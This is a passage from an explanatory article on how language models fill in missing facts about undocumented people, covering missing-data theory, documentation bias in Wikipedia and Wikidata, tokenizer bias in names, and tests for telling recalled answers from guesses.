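An ensemble helps less when its members make the same mistakes. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

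These figures conflict less than they seem to. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which the first model was consistently wrong, including those the larger model answered correctly. The 87% covers only models that were wrong, and those models chose from a short list of options.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) puts a number on the problem for rough estimates of quantities. If the errors of any two estimates have correlation r, then n estimates are worth this many independent ones:

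n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Errors from repeated draws of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 draws are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates. Errors from draws of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 of those are equivalent to 1.65. Even with an unlimited number of models, the draws would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.591, or about 1.7, independent estimates.

More accurate models also tend to agree more when they are wrong, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Shared training text is one likely reason, especially where demographic priors are involved. If five companies train their models on much the same web pages, all five models will learn that most surveyors with a certain type of name come from A. They may then all answer "A" for someone born in B. An ensemble is therefore better at exposing a mistake peculiar to one model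 than at exposing a fill-in from a prior that all its members share. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), models often chose the same answers even to questions about invented concepts, which have no true answers.

### Drawing from donors

Van Buuren suggests changing how a model produces its answers. A language model gives each possible token a score, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Van Buuren suspects that softmax concentrates too much probability on the most likely answer when information is missing. The proposed alternative would imitate predictive mean matching, which copies a value from one of several similar cases. Asked for a person's eye color with no other information, the model would draw an answer from the whole population. Given the person's hair color, it would draw from a narrower group of similar people.

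Van Buuren proposed this system but did not build or test it. Softmax may not be the main cause of overconfidence, since it can represent a 70/20/10 split exactly if the scores are right. The increase in confident errors after post-training suggests that much of the problem lies in the scores. A model's weights also contain no list of surveyors from which to draw a donor. It is easier to put real donors in the prompt, as Holtdirk and colleagues did.

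### When researchers ask a model to impute

Holtdirk and colleagues tested how well language models impute missing answers in opinion surveys. They took 500 respondents at a time from the Pew Research Center's American panel and deleted half the answers to one question. A model then received each person's demographic details, including political ideology, and in some versions the answers of 10 or 100 similar respondents. Each method filled in the missing answers five times.

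The researchers used the completed data to estimate how strongly the answers were related to political ideology, and pooled the five results with Rubin's rules. They compared the pooled estimate with the estimate from everyone who had answered the question. Their main statistical baseline was MICE, a widely used multiple imputation program that van Buuren co-developed. The table gives the results for 140 questions when the researchers deleted answers completely at random.

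| Method | Median absolute error | Median interval width | Intervals containing the correct value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No answers deleted | 0.026 | 0.156 | 96% |
| Leave out people with missing answers | 0.040 | 0.231 | 96% |
| MICE | 0.038 | 0.232 | 96% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, 100 similar respondents | 0.035 | 0.194 | 91% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, no examples | 0.045 | 0.181 | 76% |
| Qwen3 30B, 100 similar respondents | 0.036 | 0.205 | 84% |
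| Qwen3 30B, no examples | 0.064 | 0.183 | 64% |

With 100 examples, the language models' estimates were about as accurate as those from MICE, but their intervals were narrower and missed the correct value more often. The versions without examples did worse than leaving out the people whose answers were missing. These versions are the closest to a chatbot answering a question about an unknown surveyor, because they relied on what the model already associated with the person's traits.

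How the researchers asked for an answer made a large difference. In preliminary tests of 84 setups with Qwen3 30B, some prompts asked for a single answer, while others asked for a probability for each option, which software used to draw the imputations. Asking for probabilities gave some of the lowest errors, though it helped the smaller Qwen3 8B less. The researchers used this method for all the models in the table. For GPT-OSS 120B, they asked only once per missing answer and drew all five imputations from the stated probabilities. Repeated questioning may therefore be unnecessary when a model can state a reasonable distribution.

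Accuracy was a poor guide for choosing a setup. For Qwen3 30B, the ranking of setups by how often they filled in the right answer had a correlation of at most 0.32 with their ranking by the error or coverage of the final estimate.

Holtdirk and colleagues checked whether the low coverage came from improper imputation, which makes intervals too narrow by leaving out uncertainty about the model. They repeated the procedure 100 times for two questions with Qwen3 30B. One asked how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of getting a top executive job. With 100 examples, only 19% of the intervals contained the correct value, compared with 93% for MICE. On the other question, about how often people see misleading altered videos or images, coverage was 96%, compared with 93% for MICE. They found that the intervals were wide enough for the amount by which the estimates varied. The estimates for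 the first question were systematically off, so drawing new weights for each imputation would not necessarily have helped.

Coverage also varied by topic. In the main comparison, which includes other patterns of missing answers, coverage fell as low as 50% for Qwen3 30B and 76% for GPT-OSS 120B, with the lowest figures on surveys about race and about gender and leadership. Coverage for MICE never fell below 86%. MICE learns only from the survey at hand, while a language model also draws on associations from its training text, which may not match what the respondents think.

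Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* that those associations can also be an advantage. They compared five language models with six other methods on 20 public datasets and nine synthetic ones. The table shows the average error, as a share of each column's range, when values were missing completely at random. The figures for the public datasets are averages over the three missing rates tested.

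| Method | Public datasets | Synthetic datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MICE | 0.226 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.169 | 0.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.172 | 0.225 |

The language models did worse on the synthetic datasets than on the public ones, apparently because the synthetic columns had no real-world meaning that the models could use. The synthetic datasets weren't harder in general, since MICE did better on them.

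Mangussi and colleagues chose the public datasets by asking a Gemini model to name some. The list included Iris, a set of flower measurements that appears in many tutorials. The models may have learned how such measurements usually relate to one another, or they may have memorized some of the missing numbers, in which case they were recalling values instead of imputing them.

The study used a temperature of 0.1 and measured only how close each filled-in value was to the true one. It therefore tested language models as single imputers and doesn't show whether they represent uncertainty well.

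### Facts that were never missing

The comparison with imputation assumes that the model lacks the value. In van Buuren's experiment, the passage was missing from the prompt, but GPT-4o mini had probably been trained on much of Wikipedia. Some of its varied answers may have come from failed recall of something it had learned.

In Calderon and colleagues' tests on facts from Wikipedia, such failures accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. True answers can also rank low among a model's options, so a few samples will rarely include them. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but rated it above every wrong answer when researchers supplied the candidates.

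This weakens the analogy in two ways. A wide spread doesn't prove that the value is missing, since the model may have encoded the fact but failed to retrieve it. The spread also may not reflect everything the model has encoded, because a sampled answer uses only the information the prompt brings out, whereas each draw in multiple imputation uses all the information in the imputation model.

A user who sees only the answers should doubt them in both cases, but a hint can help only if the model has learned the fact. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for this difference by supplying the first token of the correct answer and checking whether the model can complete the rest. It also supplies the beginnings of wrong answers of the same type that were equally likely beforehand, because a model could complete the name of country B from its first few letters without having learned anything about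 the surveyor.

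## What if undocumented people differ from documented ones?

So far, the 100 surveyors have come from countries A, B and C in the same proportions as the surveyors described in the corpus. Real undocumented people may differ from documented ones, since newspapers, encyclopedias and websites mostly write about people because of something they did. A model learns its demographic priors from documented people, so those priors can be accurate for them and badly wrong for everyone else.

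### Athletes who share a name

Suppose 10,000 people share a name and 200 of them are athletes. The corpus documents half the athletes, because sports pages report results, but only 1% of the others.

| | Documented | Undocumented | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athletes | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Others | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Everyone | 198 | 9,802 | 10,000 |
| Share who are athletes | 51% | 1% | 2% |

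A model that learned from the 198 documented people would give a 51% chance that someone with this name is an athlete. It would be perfectly calibrated on documented people, and a benchmark drawn only from them would show no problem. For undocumented people, its estimate would be about 50 percentage points too high. If it always gave the more likely answer, it would call all 9,802 of them athletes and be right for 100.

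Sampling the model repeatedly would not correct this, because every draw would come from the same wrong distribution. Manski makes this point about multiple imputation. As the sample grows, each completed dataset leads to the same estimate, so the choice of distribution matters much more than the number of draws.

### Three kinds of missingness

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), Rubin worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that causes data to be missing. The framework adds a second table, R, with the same rows and columns as the data. In van Buuren's *Concepts in incomplete data*, a cell of R is 1 if the value is observed and 0 if it is missing. Y_obs stands for the observed values and Y_mis for the missing ones, which exist but are hidden. The missingness mechanism, with parameters ψ, is the process that determines R.

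Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if every value has the same chance of being missing:

Pr(R = 0 | Y_obs, Y_mis, ψ) = Pr(R = 0 | ψ)

Biographies would be missing completely at random (MCAR) if the software that collects web pages failed to save one in ten, purely by chance. Van Buuren, in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out.

Data are missing at random (MAR) if the chance depends only on values that are observed:

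Pr(R = 0 | Y_obs, Y_mis, ψ) = Pr(R = 0 | Y_obs, ψ)

Suppose we know everyone's occupation, and biographies of surveyors leave out the birthplace more often than biographies of physicists do. If surveyors born in A, B and C are all equally likely to have theirs left out, and the same goes for physicists, the birthplaces are "missing at random". The term is a little misleading, since the gaps are random only within each occupation.

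Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance that a value is missing still depends on something unobserved, such as the value itself, after accounting for the observed data. The formula then can't be simplified. Birthplaces would be MNAR if surveyors born abroad were more likely than others to leave theirs out of their biographies.

Wikidata's entries on sexual orientation are probably a real example of this difference. According to Kronk, only 0.23% of the people in Wikidata have a stated sexual orientation, and 75.5% of those are listed as something other than heterosexual. In the Ipsos surveys Kronk used as a baseline, the figure is about 12%. Editors seem to record sexual orientation mainly when it isn't the one most people would assume. Treating every blank as "heterosexual" doesn't work either, because the non-heterosexual share then falls below 0.2%.

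Rubin showed that an analyst using likelihood or Bayesian methods can ignore the mechanism that causes data to be missing if the data are missing at random and the mechanism's parameters are distinct from the ones of interest. Statisticians then call the mechanism ignorable. In practice, missing values follow the same distribution as observed values in otherwise similar cases, so the analyst can fill the gaps from the observed data. The analyst must still account for whatever affects missingness, which in the surveyors' case is occupation.

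Selection can badly distort a model's answer to one question without affecting its answer to another. If the model has only a name to go on, the athletes' occupations are missing not at random, because the chance of being documented depends on the occupation itself. But if a user says that someone is an athlete and asks for a birthplace, the prior learned from documented athletes may well be fine, because undocumented athletes with that name may come from the same places.

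Adding information can make the assumption more realistic. Van Buuren's example is a study in which some of the heavier teenagers refuse to be weighed but might let someone measure their waist. Because waist size helps predict weight, once it is known, whether a teenager's weight is missing depends less on the weight itself. Giving a model a person's occupation or employer could help in the same way.

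Van Buuren's book covers only cases where R, the record of which values are missing, is fully known, and this isn't true for language models. The book illustrates the cases it excludes with a questionnaire that lists diseases and asks people to tick those they have. An empty box could mean that the person doesn't have the disease or that they skipped the question. Similarly, a corpus doesn't mark which facts about the surveyor are missing.

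### Who gets written about

Whom Wikipedia and Wikidata cover gives some idea of how strongly documentation depends on who a person is. Koren (2025) counted the women on five lists of essential topics that Wikipedia editors maintain, in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*. The table also includes Kronk's figure for Wikidata and March 2026 figures for all biographies on English Wikipedia. The March 2026 figures come from WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write about women.

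| Source | People | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Essential topics, 1,000 articles (first list) | 203 | 5.4% |
| Essential topics, 1,000 articles (second list) | 110 | 8.2% |
| Essential topics, 10,000 articles (first list) | 1,919 | 9.8% |
| Essential topics, 10,000 articles (second list) | 1,955 | 10.2% |
| Essential topics, 50,000 articles | 14,645 | 16.8% |
| All English Wikipedia biographies | 2.1 million | 20.3% |
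| Wikidata entries with a stated gender | 5.2 million | 28.7% |

The share would be about half among all the people who have ever lived. The stricter the selection, the less those selected resemble everyone else. Birth years show the same pattern. People born in 1922 or later make up 39% of the longest list, but the list of 110 people includes only one, Michael Jackson.

Koren argues that some of the gender gap in Wikipedia's biographies is to be expected, because women have historically had fewer chances to become notable. This matters for judging Wikipedia's editors, but whatever the cause of the gap, a prior learned from these biographies is misleading about undocumented people.

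Athletes were a plausible choice for the example. In *Wikigender*, Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés (2022) sorted the 100 most common occupations in English Wikipedia biographies into ten fields. Sport was the largest, followed by the arts and politics.

Documented people also come disproportionately from Europe and North America. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025) examined about 237,000 Wikipedia biographies of people born between 1100 and 1900, and 77.9% were about people who lived in Europe or North America. In Kronk's data, Western Europe and North America account for about 53% of citizenship statements but only 14% of the world's population. That is about seven times as many statements per resident as in the rest of the world, although many of the people in Wikidata are dead and the population figure covers only the living.

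Only 2.5% of the birthplaces that Kronk could classify were rural, compared with a global baseline of 27.4%. But Kronk could not classify another 508,270 birthplaces, many of which had no coordinates in Wikidata. Villages may be especially likely to lack coordinates, since Kronk recommends adding them for small towns and villages. If all the unclassified birthplaces were rural, the rural share would be 24%, so missing data may explain part of the gap.

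An entry can also lack some facts about a person, and those gaps may have a different cause from the absence of an entry. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on Wikidata's gaps, cites an analysis of entries for members of the European Parliament, which found no significant difference between men and women in how much family information their entries contained. Parliamentarians get an entry because of their office, so comparing them avoids much of the selection that affects other groups.

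Who gets documented can also change over time. PsyPost's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* reports that earlier studies found male academics in sociology, economics and physics about twice as likely as their female colleagues to have a Wikipedia biography. But at 146 leading US research universities, female biology professors are now more likely than male ones to have a biography, according to ThePrint's *Wikipedia's gender gap is reversing* (2026). A correction based on ten-year-old data about physicists could therefore make a model's guesses about biologists worse.

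A training corpus also contains local newspapers, company websites and forum posts, which cover many people who would never get a Wikipedia article. Koren's figures suggest that less selective sources are less skewed, though they would still favor people who do things in public.

### Names in a model's vocabulary

Unequal documentation may also affect how a model processes a name. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are generally single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. "Emily" may be one token, while "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee". In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register against the tokenizers of 12 models. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12.

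Among 7,469 of the more common names, about 50% of men's names had their own token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 26% of women's names. The share was 47% for names associated with White voters, 46% for Asian and Pacific Islander voters and 18% for Black voters.

Part of the difference arises because some names are longer or less common. After adjusting for both, the odds that a man's name had its own token were still 3.4 times those for a woman's name. The odds for names associated with Black voters were 0.42 times those for names associated with White voters. Developers usually build vocabularies from the character strings that appear most often in a sample of text. The remaining gaps are what one would expect if that text mentioned men and White people out of proportion to their share of the population.

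Nayeem and Rafiei also tested whether models respond differently to names that have their own token. They paired these names with names that didn't have one, matching them on race, gender, length and how common they were. They then gave three small models prompts that used the names in hiring, lending, fellowship and medical assessments. The probabilities of adjectives such as "promising" or "worried" differed systematically between the two kinds of name. Two people from the same demographic group may therefore get different treatment because of how their names are spelled.

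This doesn't show that splitting a name into several tokens causes the difference, because names with their own token may have appeared more often in training. The study measured judgments about people rather than answers about birthplaces, but Badhe and colleagues list the splitting of rare names among the obstacles to storing facts about little-known entities. A model may store fewer facts about people with rarely written names and be less reliable about what is typical of them.

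### Why the documented people can't settle it

Suppose a researcher knows that 10,000 people have the name in the athlete example, and knows the occupations of the 198 who are documented. The number of athletes among the other 9,802 depends on how much more likely athletes are to be documented than non-athletes.

| Athletes' chance of being documented, compared with others | Athletes among all 10,000 | Share of athletes among the undocumented |
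| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 5,051 | 51% |
| 2 times as high | 3,378 | 33% |
| 10 times as high | 926 | 8% |
| 50 times as high | 200 | 1% |

Every row leads to exactly 100 documented athletes and 98 documented others. The data are missing at random in the first row but not in the other three. The researcher's data fit all four rows equally well, and collecting more biographies of the same kind wouldn't show which one is right.

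Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved this in general in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. They start with any MNAR model fitted to the data, keep what it implies about the observed values, and replace only what it implies about the missing ones so that the result satisfies MAR. Both models fit the observed data equally well but generally predict different missing values. An analyst can test MAR against a particular MNAR model, but the result depends on assuming that the MNAR model has the right form.

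In Kronk's study, a statistical test rejected MCAR for every attribute examined. Further regressions suggested that gender, citizenship, birthplace, language and occupation were missing at random, but that ethnicity and sexual orientation were not. Kronk notes that they can't prove which mechanism applies without the missing values.

Outside information can settle the question. If the researcher tracked down 100 of the undocumented people at random, the first row of the table predicts about 51 athletes among them and the last row about one. A corpus may also contain such information in aggregate, such as census tables that count surveyors and athletes without naming them. A model could have learned from these that few people are athletes, even though half the people it has read about with this name are, but it may not use that knowledge when someone asks about an individual.

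### Weighting the people who are documented

If the researcher knows each group's chance of being documented, the simplest correction is to weight each documented person by one divided by that chance. Each documented athlete then counts as 1/0.5 = 2 people, and each documented non-athlete as 1/0.01 = 100. The weighted totals are 200 athletes and 9,800 non-athletes, which match the true numbers.

These chances are hard to find out. Here, calculating them requires a count of the athletes among all 10,000 people, for example from a census, and a researcher with that count already knows how many are athletes. Weights are more useful when they also help with another question, such as where people with this name were born.

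Coarse categories cause a subtler problem. The 98 documented people who aren't athletes represent 9,800 people, but they were probably documented for a reason too. If half of them are singers, the weighted table will contain 4,900 singers. Weighting by exact occupation would fix that, but it can't account for occupations whose members are never documented.

### Shifting the prior

Sensitivity analysis measures how far the missing values would have to differ from the observed ones to change the conclusion. Van Buuren, in *Nonignorable missing data*, describes a simple version for numbers, in which the analyst adds a stated amount, δ, to every imputed value and repeats the analysis.

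The example is a hypothetical population in which people with low blood pressure are less likely to have it measured. The average is 151.6 for the 88% of people with a measurement and 138.6 for the 12% without one. A δ of −13 would therefore be right, and van Buuren considers −20 too extreme. Because few values are missing, the average for everyone is 150, only 1.6 below the observed average. In the athlete example, 98% of the values are missing, so the observed average differs from the overall average by almost as much as the two groups differ from each other.

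For categories such as birthplaces, the shift can be expressed as a ratio. In the example of the 70/20/10 split among documented surveyors, suppose the corpus documents only a small fraction of the surveyors with such names. The table shows the split among the undocumented if surveyors from A are more likely to be documented than those from B or C.

| Chance of being documented for surveyors from A, compared with B and C | A | B | C |
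| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 times as high | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| 3.5 times as high | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 7 times as high | 25% | 50% | 25% |

"A" remains the best guess until surveyors from A are 3.5 times as likely to be documented as other surveyors. A smaller difference is enough to make the model's confidence inaccurate. If surveyors from A are twice as likely to be documented, a model that says "A" with 70% confidence is overconfident by 16 percentage points.

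Western Europe and North America have about 7 times as many citizenship statements per resident as the rest of the world. If A were France and B and C were former French colonies, a difference that large would make "B" the best guess. But the ratio among surveyors with similar names could be much smaller, and we can't infer it from the worldwide figure.

In *Sensitivity analysis*, van Buuren stresses that researchers must use information from outside the data to choose scenarios. If they have no firm idea of which scenarios are reasonable, van Buuren prefers a carefully built imputation model to a poorly constructed sensitivity analysis.

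### Bounds without assumptions

Manski prefers to begin with what the data imply if we assume nothing about the missing values. For a yes-or-no attribute, the lowest possible share comes from treating every missing value as "no", and the highest from treating every one as "yes". For the athletes:

Lowest share = 100 / 10,000 = 1%

Highest share = (100 + 9,802) / 10,000 = 99%

The range is almost useless, but it shows how much an estimate of 51% owes to the assumption that undocumented people resemble documented ones.

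Official statistics can also depend heavily on such assumptions. In 2001, 44% of families in the US Current Population Survey had missing income data. Manski calculates that the family poverty rate could have been anywhere from 11.0% to 31.5%. The Census Bureau filled in the missing incomes and got a rate of 14.6%, without evidence that those families resembled the others.

By the same method, women make up between 23% and 43% of the people in Kronk's Wikidata counts, because the 20% of entries that state no gender could include no women or only women. So women are a minority in Wikidata whatever the missing genders are. The range for the share born in rural places is much less informative, from 0.7% to 72%.

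Assumptions narrow the range. If athletes are at least as likely to be documented as other people, their share among the 10,000 can't exceed 51%. If they are at least ten times as likely, it can't exceed 9%. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* quotes Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which says that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. Most people would accept the first assumption without data. The second needs some evidence, and the figure of 2% requires knowing the ratio exactly.

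### Being asked about

One could object that users also choose which people to ask a chatbot about, perhaps for the same reasons that journalists choose which people to write about. An undocumented person whom users ask about may therefore be more like documented people than the athlete table implies.

How much this matters depends on how selective the users are. Let r be the number of times more often they ask about an athlete than about someone else with the same name. For an undocumented person whom someone asks about,

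odds of being an athlete = (200 / 9,800) × r × (0.5 / 0.99)

The first factor is the ratio of athletes to others in the population. The last is the ratio of their chances of being undocumented, 50% for athletes and 99% for others. If users ask about athletes ten times as often, the odds are about 0.10, a 9% chance. For the model's 51% to be right, users would have to ask about athletes 99 times as often.

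That might be realistic for a chatbot on a sports website. But Nayeem and Rafiei point out that names also reach assistants through résumés, applications and email signatures. A recruiter's reason for asking about an applicant has little to do with whether anyone has written about that person. Selection by users could therefore make undocumented people more similar to documented ones in one setting and barely change anything in another. A company that runs a chatbot could estimate r from a sample of its users' questions, but the model usually has only the current question.

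The wording of a question can supply some of the missing information. The person is much more likely to be an athlete if the user asks "Which club did she play for?" than if the user asks "Who is she?" But the user may be mistaken, and the experiments with invented festivals and disasters show that some models readily accept a false assumption in a question.

Finding no facts about someone is also evidence, but it lowers the odds. In the athlete example it only halves them, because half of the athletes are undocumented. But if the corpus documents 99% of Olympic medalists and only 1% of other people, finding no facts about someone makes the odds that they won a medal about 99 times lower. To use this evidence, a model needs some internal signal that distinguishes people it has learned about from people it hasn't.

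## How can a filled-in answer be told from a recalled one?

A filled-in answer can look exactly like a recalled one, so researchers need evidence beyond the answer itself. They can change the question and see how the answer changes, which works with any chatbot, or examine the network while it produces the answer, which requires access to its weights.

### Four ways to complete a sentence

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where the author was born, or it may have relied on her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use this example to introduce PRISM, a method for collecting test sentences that separate such cases. It applies three criteria:

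1. The model is completing a fact, so the answer has to be of the right kind, such as a place.
2. The answer is stable, meaning that it is among the model's three most likely answers for at least five rewordings of the sentence.
3. No surface cue, such as the sound of the name, explains the answer.

These criteria define four scenarios. The examples come from GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

| Scenario | Completes a fact | Stable | Free of surface cues | Example |
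| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic language modeling | no | | | "Nara also enjoyed success in": "the" |
| Guesswork | yes | no | | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": "Russia" (correct: Berlin) |
| Heuristics recall | yes | yes | no | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": "Ukraine" |
| Exact fact recall | yes | yes | yes | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": "Singapore" |

A filled-in answer can be either guesswork or heuristics recall. If nearly everyone in a group comes from one country, the model will probably name that country however the question is worded. If the group is only weakly associated with any one country, the model may name a different one each time.

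Saynova and colleagues check for surface cues with three filters. The first flags answers that appear in the name, such as "Hell" for the invented Olre Hellspirit. The second, taken from Poerner and colleagues' work on LAMA-UHN, prompts the model for where the name is common and flags the answer if it is among the ten most likely replies. The third replaces the name with "He", "She" or "It" and flags the answer if it is still in the top ten. For example, GPT-2 XL answered that the invented Balo Windhair was a citizen of Canada, apparently because of the prompt's wording alone.

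The researchers took names such as Serok Nuvrome and Balo Windhair from an online name generator, which supplied fantasy names as well as German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese ones. They removed any name that exactly matched a Wikidata entry. Any stable answer about these invented people must therefore come from a heuristic.

Saynova and colleagues also applied the filters to 1,209 facts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Earlier researchers had used these items to study how models recall facts. The team considers 510 of the completions likely to rest on heuristics, because the filters flagged 335 for the wording of the sentence, 155 for the name and 20 for both.

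A flag shows only that the model could have guessed the answer. The name filter would flag a Japanese politician's citizenship even if the model had learned it. The filters flagged 47% of the items about subjects with few Wikipedia page views and 41% of the rest, and that gap should be much larger if the flags mostly marked guesses. The 510 therefore probably include many facts that GPT-2 XL had learned and could also have guessed.

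The filters also miss some cues. Ong is a common surname in Singapore, so the table's example of exact recall could be a guess from the name. Saynova and colleagues designed PRISM to collect clear examples of each scenario, not to classify every answer a model gives.

### The name-only baseline

Invented names can also help to test a single answer about a real person. Suppose a model says that a particular surveyor comes from A. A tester makes up 50 people with the same type of name, asks the same question about each, and averages the probability that the model gives to "A". This average is the name-only baseline, because it shows what the model would answer if it had only the name to go on. The tester then compares it with the probability for the real person:

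log ratio = ln (probability of "A" for the real name / average probability of "A" for the invented names)

The figures in this table are made up to illustrate the calculation.

| Real name | Invented names | Log ratio | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 92% | 90% | 0.02 | almost nothing in the answer is individual |
| 92% | 15% | 1.8 | the answer depends heavily on this particular name |
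| 60% | 90% | −0.4 | something about this name points away from A |

In the first row, the model would have given much the same answer for any of the invented people, so the user learns little from it beyond where people with such names tend to come from, though it may still be correct. In the second row, "A" is about six times as likely with the real name as with the invented ones, so the model associates this name with A for some reason other than the type of name it is.

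That reason may be recall, but it may also be confusion with someone else. GPT-2 XL consistently gave philosophy as the field of Nina Schopenhauer and anthropology as the field of Roch Chagnon, both invented people. Saynova and colleagues suspect that it mixed them up with the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. Both answers would probably have a high log ratio when compared against other German and French names, even though there was nothing to recall. A tester who finds a high ratio should therefore check for famous people with similar names.

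The log ratio is least informative when a fact is both true and typical. If the baseline is 90%, the ratio can't exceed 0.11, even if the model has learned the person's birthplace and gives it a probability of 100%. Comparing odds helps a little, because going from 90% to 92% multiplies the odds of "A" by 1.3, while going to 99.9% multiplies them by 111. But if post-training has pushed the probability close to 100% for everyone in the group, comparing odds won't separate recall from a fill-in either. The tester can then ask about something the name doesn't predict, such as the person's employer. An answer specific to this person would suggest that the model has learned something about them, though not necessarily their birthplace.

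Many chatbots don't show their probabilities, so the tester has to estimate them by asking repeatedly. With 100 answers about the real person and 100 about invented people, the difference between 92% and 90% has a standard error of about four percentage points. That is too large to tell whether the difference is real, though a difference between 92% and 15% would be obvious.

The probabilities for the invented names will also vary, so the tester should look at their spread as well as their average. If the model treats the real name no differently from 50 invented ones, the real name has about a 2% chance of getting the highest probability of the 51.

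Some of the invented names will belong to real people, since almost any realistic German or Korean name is probably in use. Saynova and colleagues could check only for exact matches in Wikidata, which leaves out most people. A shared name matters only if the model has learned about the real person. With 50 names, one such case can change the average by at most two percentage points.

### Swapping the name

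Questions often contain more than a name. If a user mentions that the surveyor studied in A's capital, the model may answer "A" because of that detail. A tester can check this by changing only the name.

| What "A" depends on | Swap in a name of the same type | Swap in a name of a different type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prior for the name type | "A" stays about as likely | "A" becomes less likely |
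| The rest of the question | "A" stays about as likely | "A" stays about as likely |
| This particular name | "A" falls to the baseline | "A" falls, often further |

BERT's answers about the native languages of French-speaking actors changed with the type of name, as in the first row. The answer "Canada" for Balo Windhair fits the second row. An answer can depend on several of these factors at once, so the size of each change matters. Like the log ratio, a swap can't distinguish recall from confusion with someone else, because recalled answers and mix-ups both depend on the particular name.

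A test for telling filled-in answers from recalled ones has to keep its wording the same throughout. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement, such as "the capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. They measured how often each model gave the answer it had memorized instead of the one in the prompt. Changing only the phrasing of the question shifted this share by up to 95 percentage points. In one medium-sized model, inserting a paragraph about plant cells before the question raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. The same kind of paragraph had the opposite effect in some other models.

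These models had to choose between two conflicting answers, so the effects may be smaller when the prompt doesn't conflict with what the model has learned. But a result from one wording may not hold for another, so a careful tester would repeat the swap with several wordings.

The names also need to be comparable in ways a reader might not notice. Nayeem and Rafiei found that models respond differently to names that have their own token. Brzezinka (2026) dealt with part of this problem in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*. The study's 240 invented Polish names of people and cities were grammatically valid and had about as many tokens as the real ones, so that length alone would not give them away.

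### Stable answers that are still guesses

GPT-2 XL gave thousands of stable answers about people and things that don't exist. A strong prior can produce the same answer across paraphrases without any recall, just as it can across repeated samples.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this by controlling how strongly surnames predicted other facts about a person. They generated profiles of 20,000 people with attributes such as birth city, university and employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute. Otherwise, the researchers chose it at random from all possible values. They trained small models on some of the profiles, then asked them about people missing from the training data.

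When ρ was 0, several methods could tell made-up answers from recalled ones fairly well, including some that use word probabilities and some that use the network's internal activity. All of them became much worse as ρ rose. At a ρ of 0.9, the surname alone predicts the attribute at least 90% of the time, so a model can have good reason to be confident about a person who wasn't in its training data.

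Wang and colleagues also trained the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. The models did so less often when surnames were more strongly linked to attributes. Larger models, up to a billion parameters, were no better at this.

The evidence from larger models is less direct. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller models questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They had no equivalent of ρ for real text, so they measured how often the things named in the question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as the things named in the model's answer. Where this overlap was higher, the models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more often. In the two smaller models, wrong answers also became harder to detect. A high overlap can mean the two things are closely connected, like a person and the city where they worked, so these results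 may reflect confusion more than demographic priors.

When a model fills in an answer from a strong prior, the name-only baseline detects this better than paraphrases or the resolution ratio, because the model would give the same stable answer for the invented people.

### Signals of a familiar name

A model might also contain a signal of whether it has learned about someone. As a network processes text, each token has a state, a long list of numbers that each layer updates. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks this state into a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature corresponds to a direction, a pattern of numbers that researchers can add to the state or remove from it.

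Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they left out the cases in between.

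They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. The separation score of a feature that detects unknown entities is

separation score = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

A feature active for 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would score 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. For features that detect known entities, the subtraction is reversed. To find features that work for every kind of entity, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. The best features were in the middle layers. One feature for unknown entities was active for "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", while the matching feature for known entities was active for Michael Jordan and "12 Angry Men".

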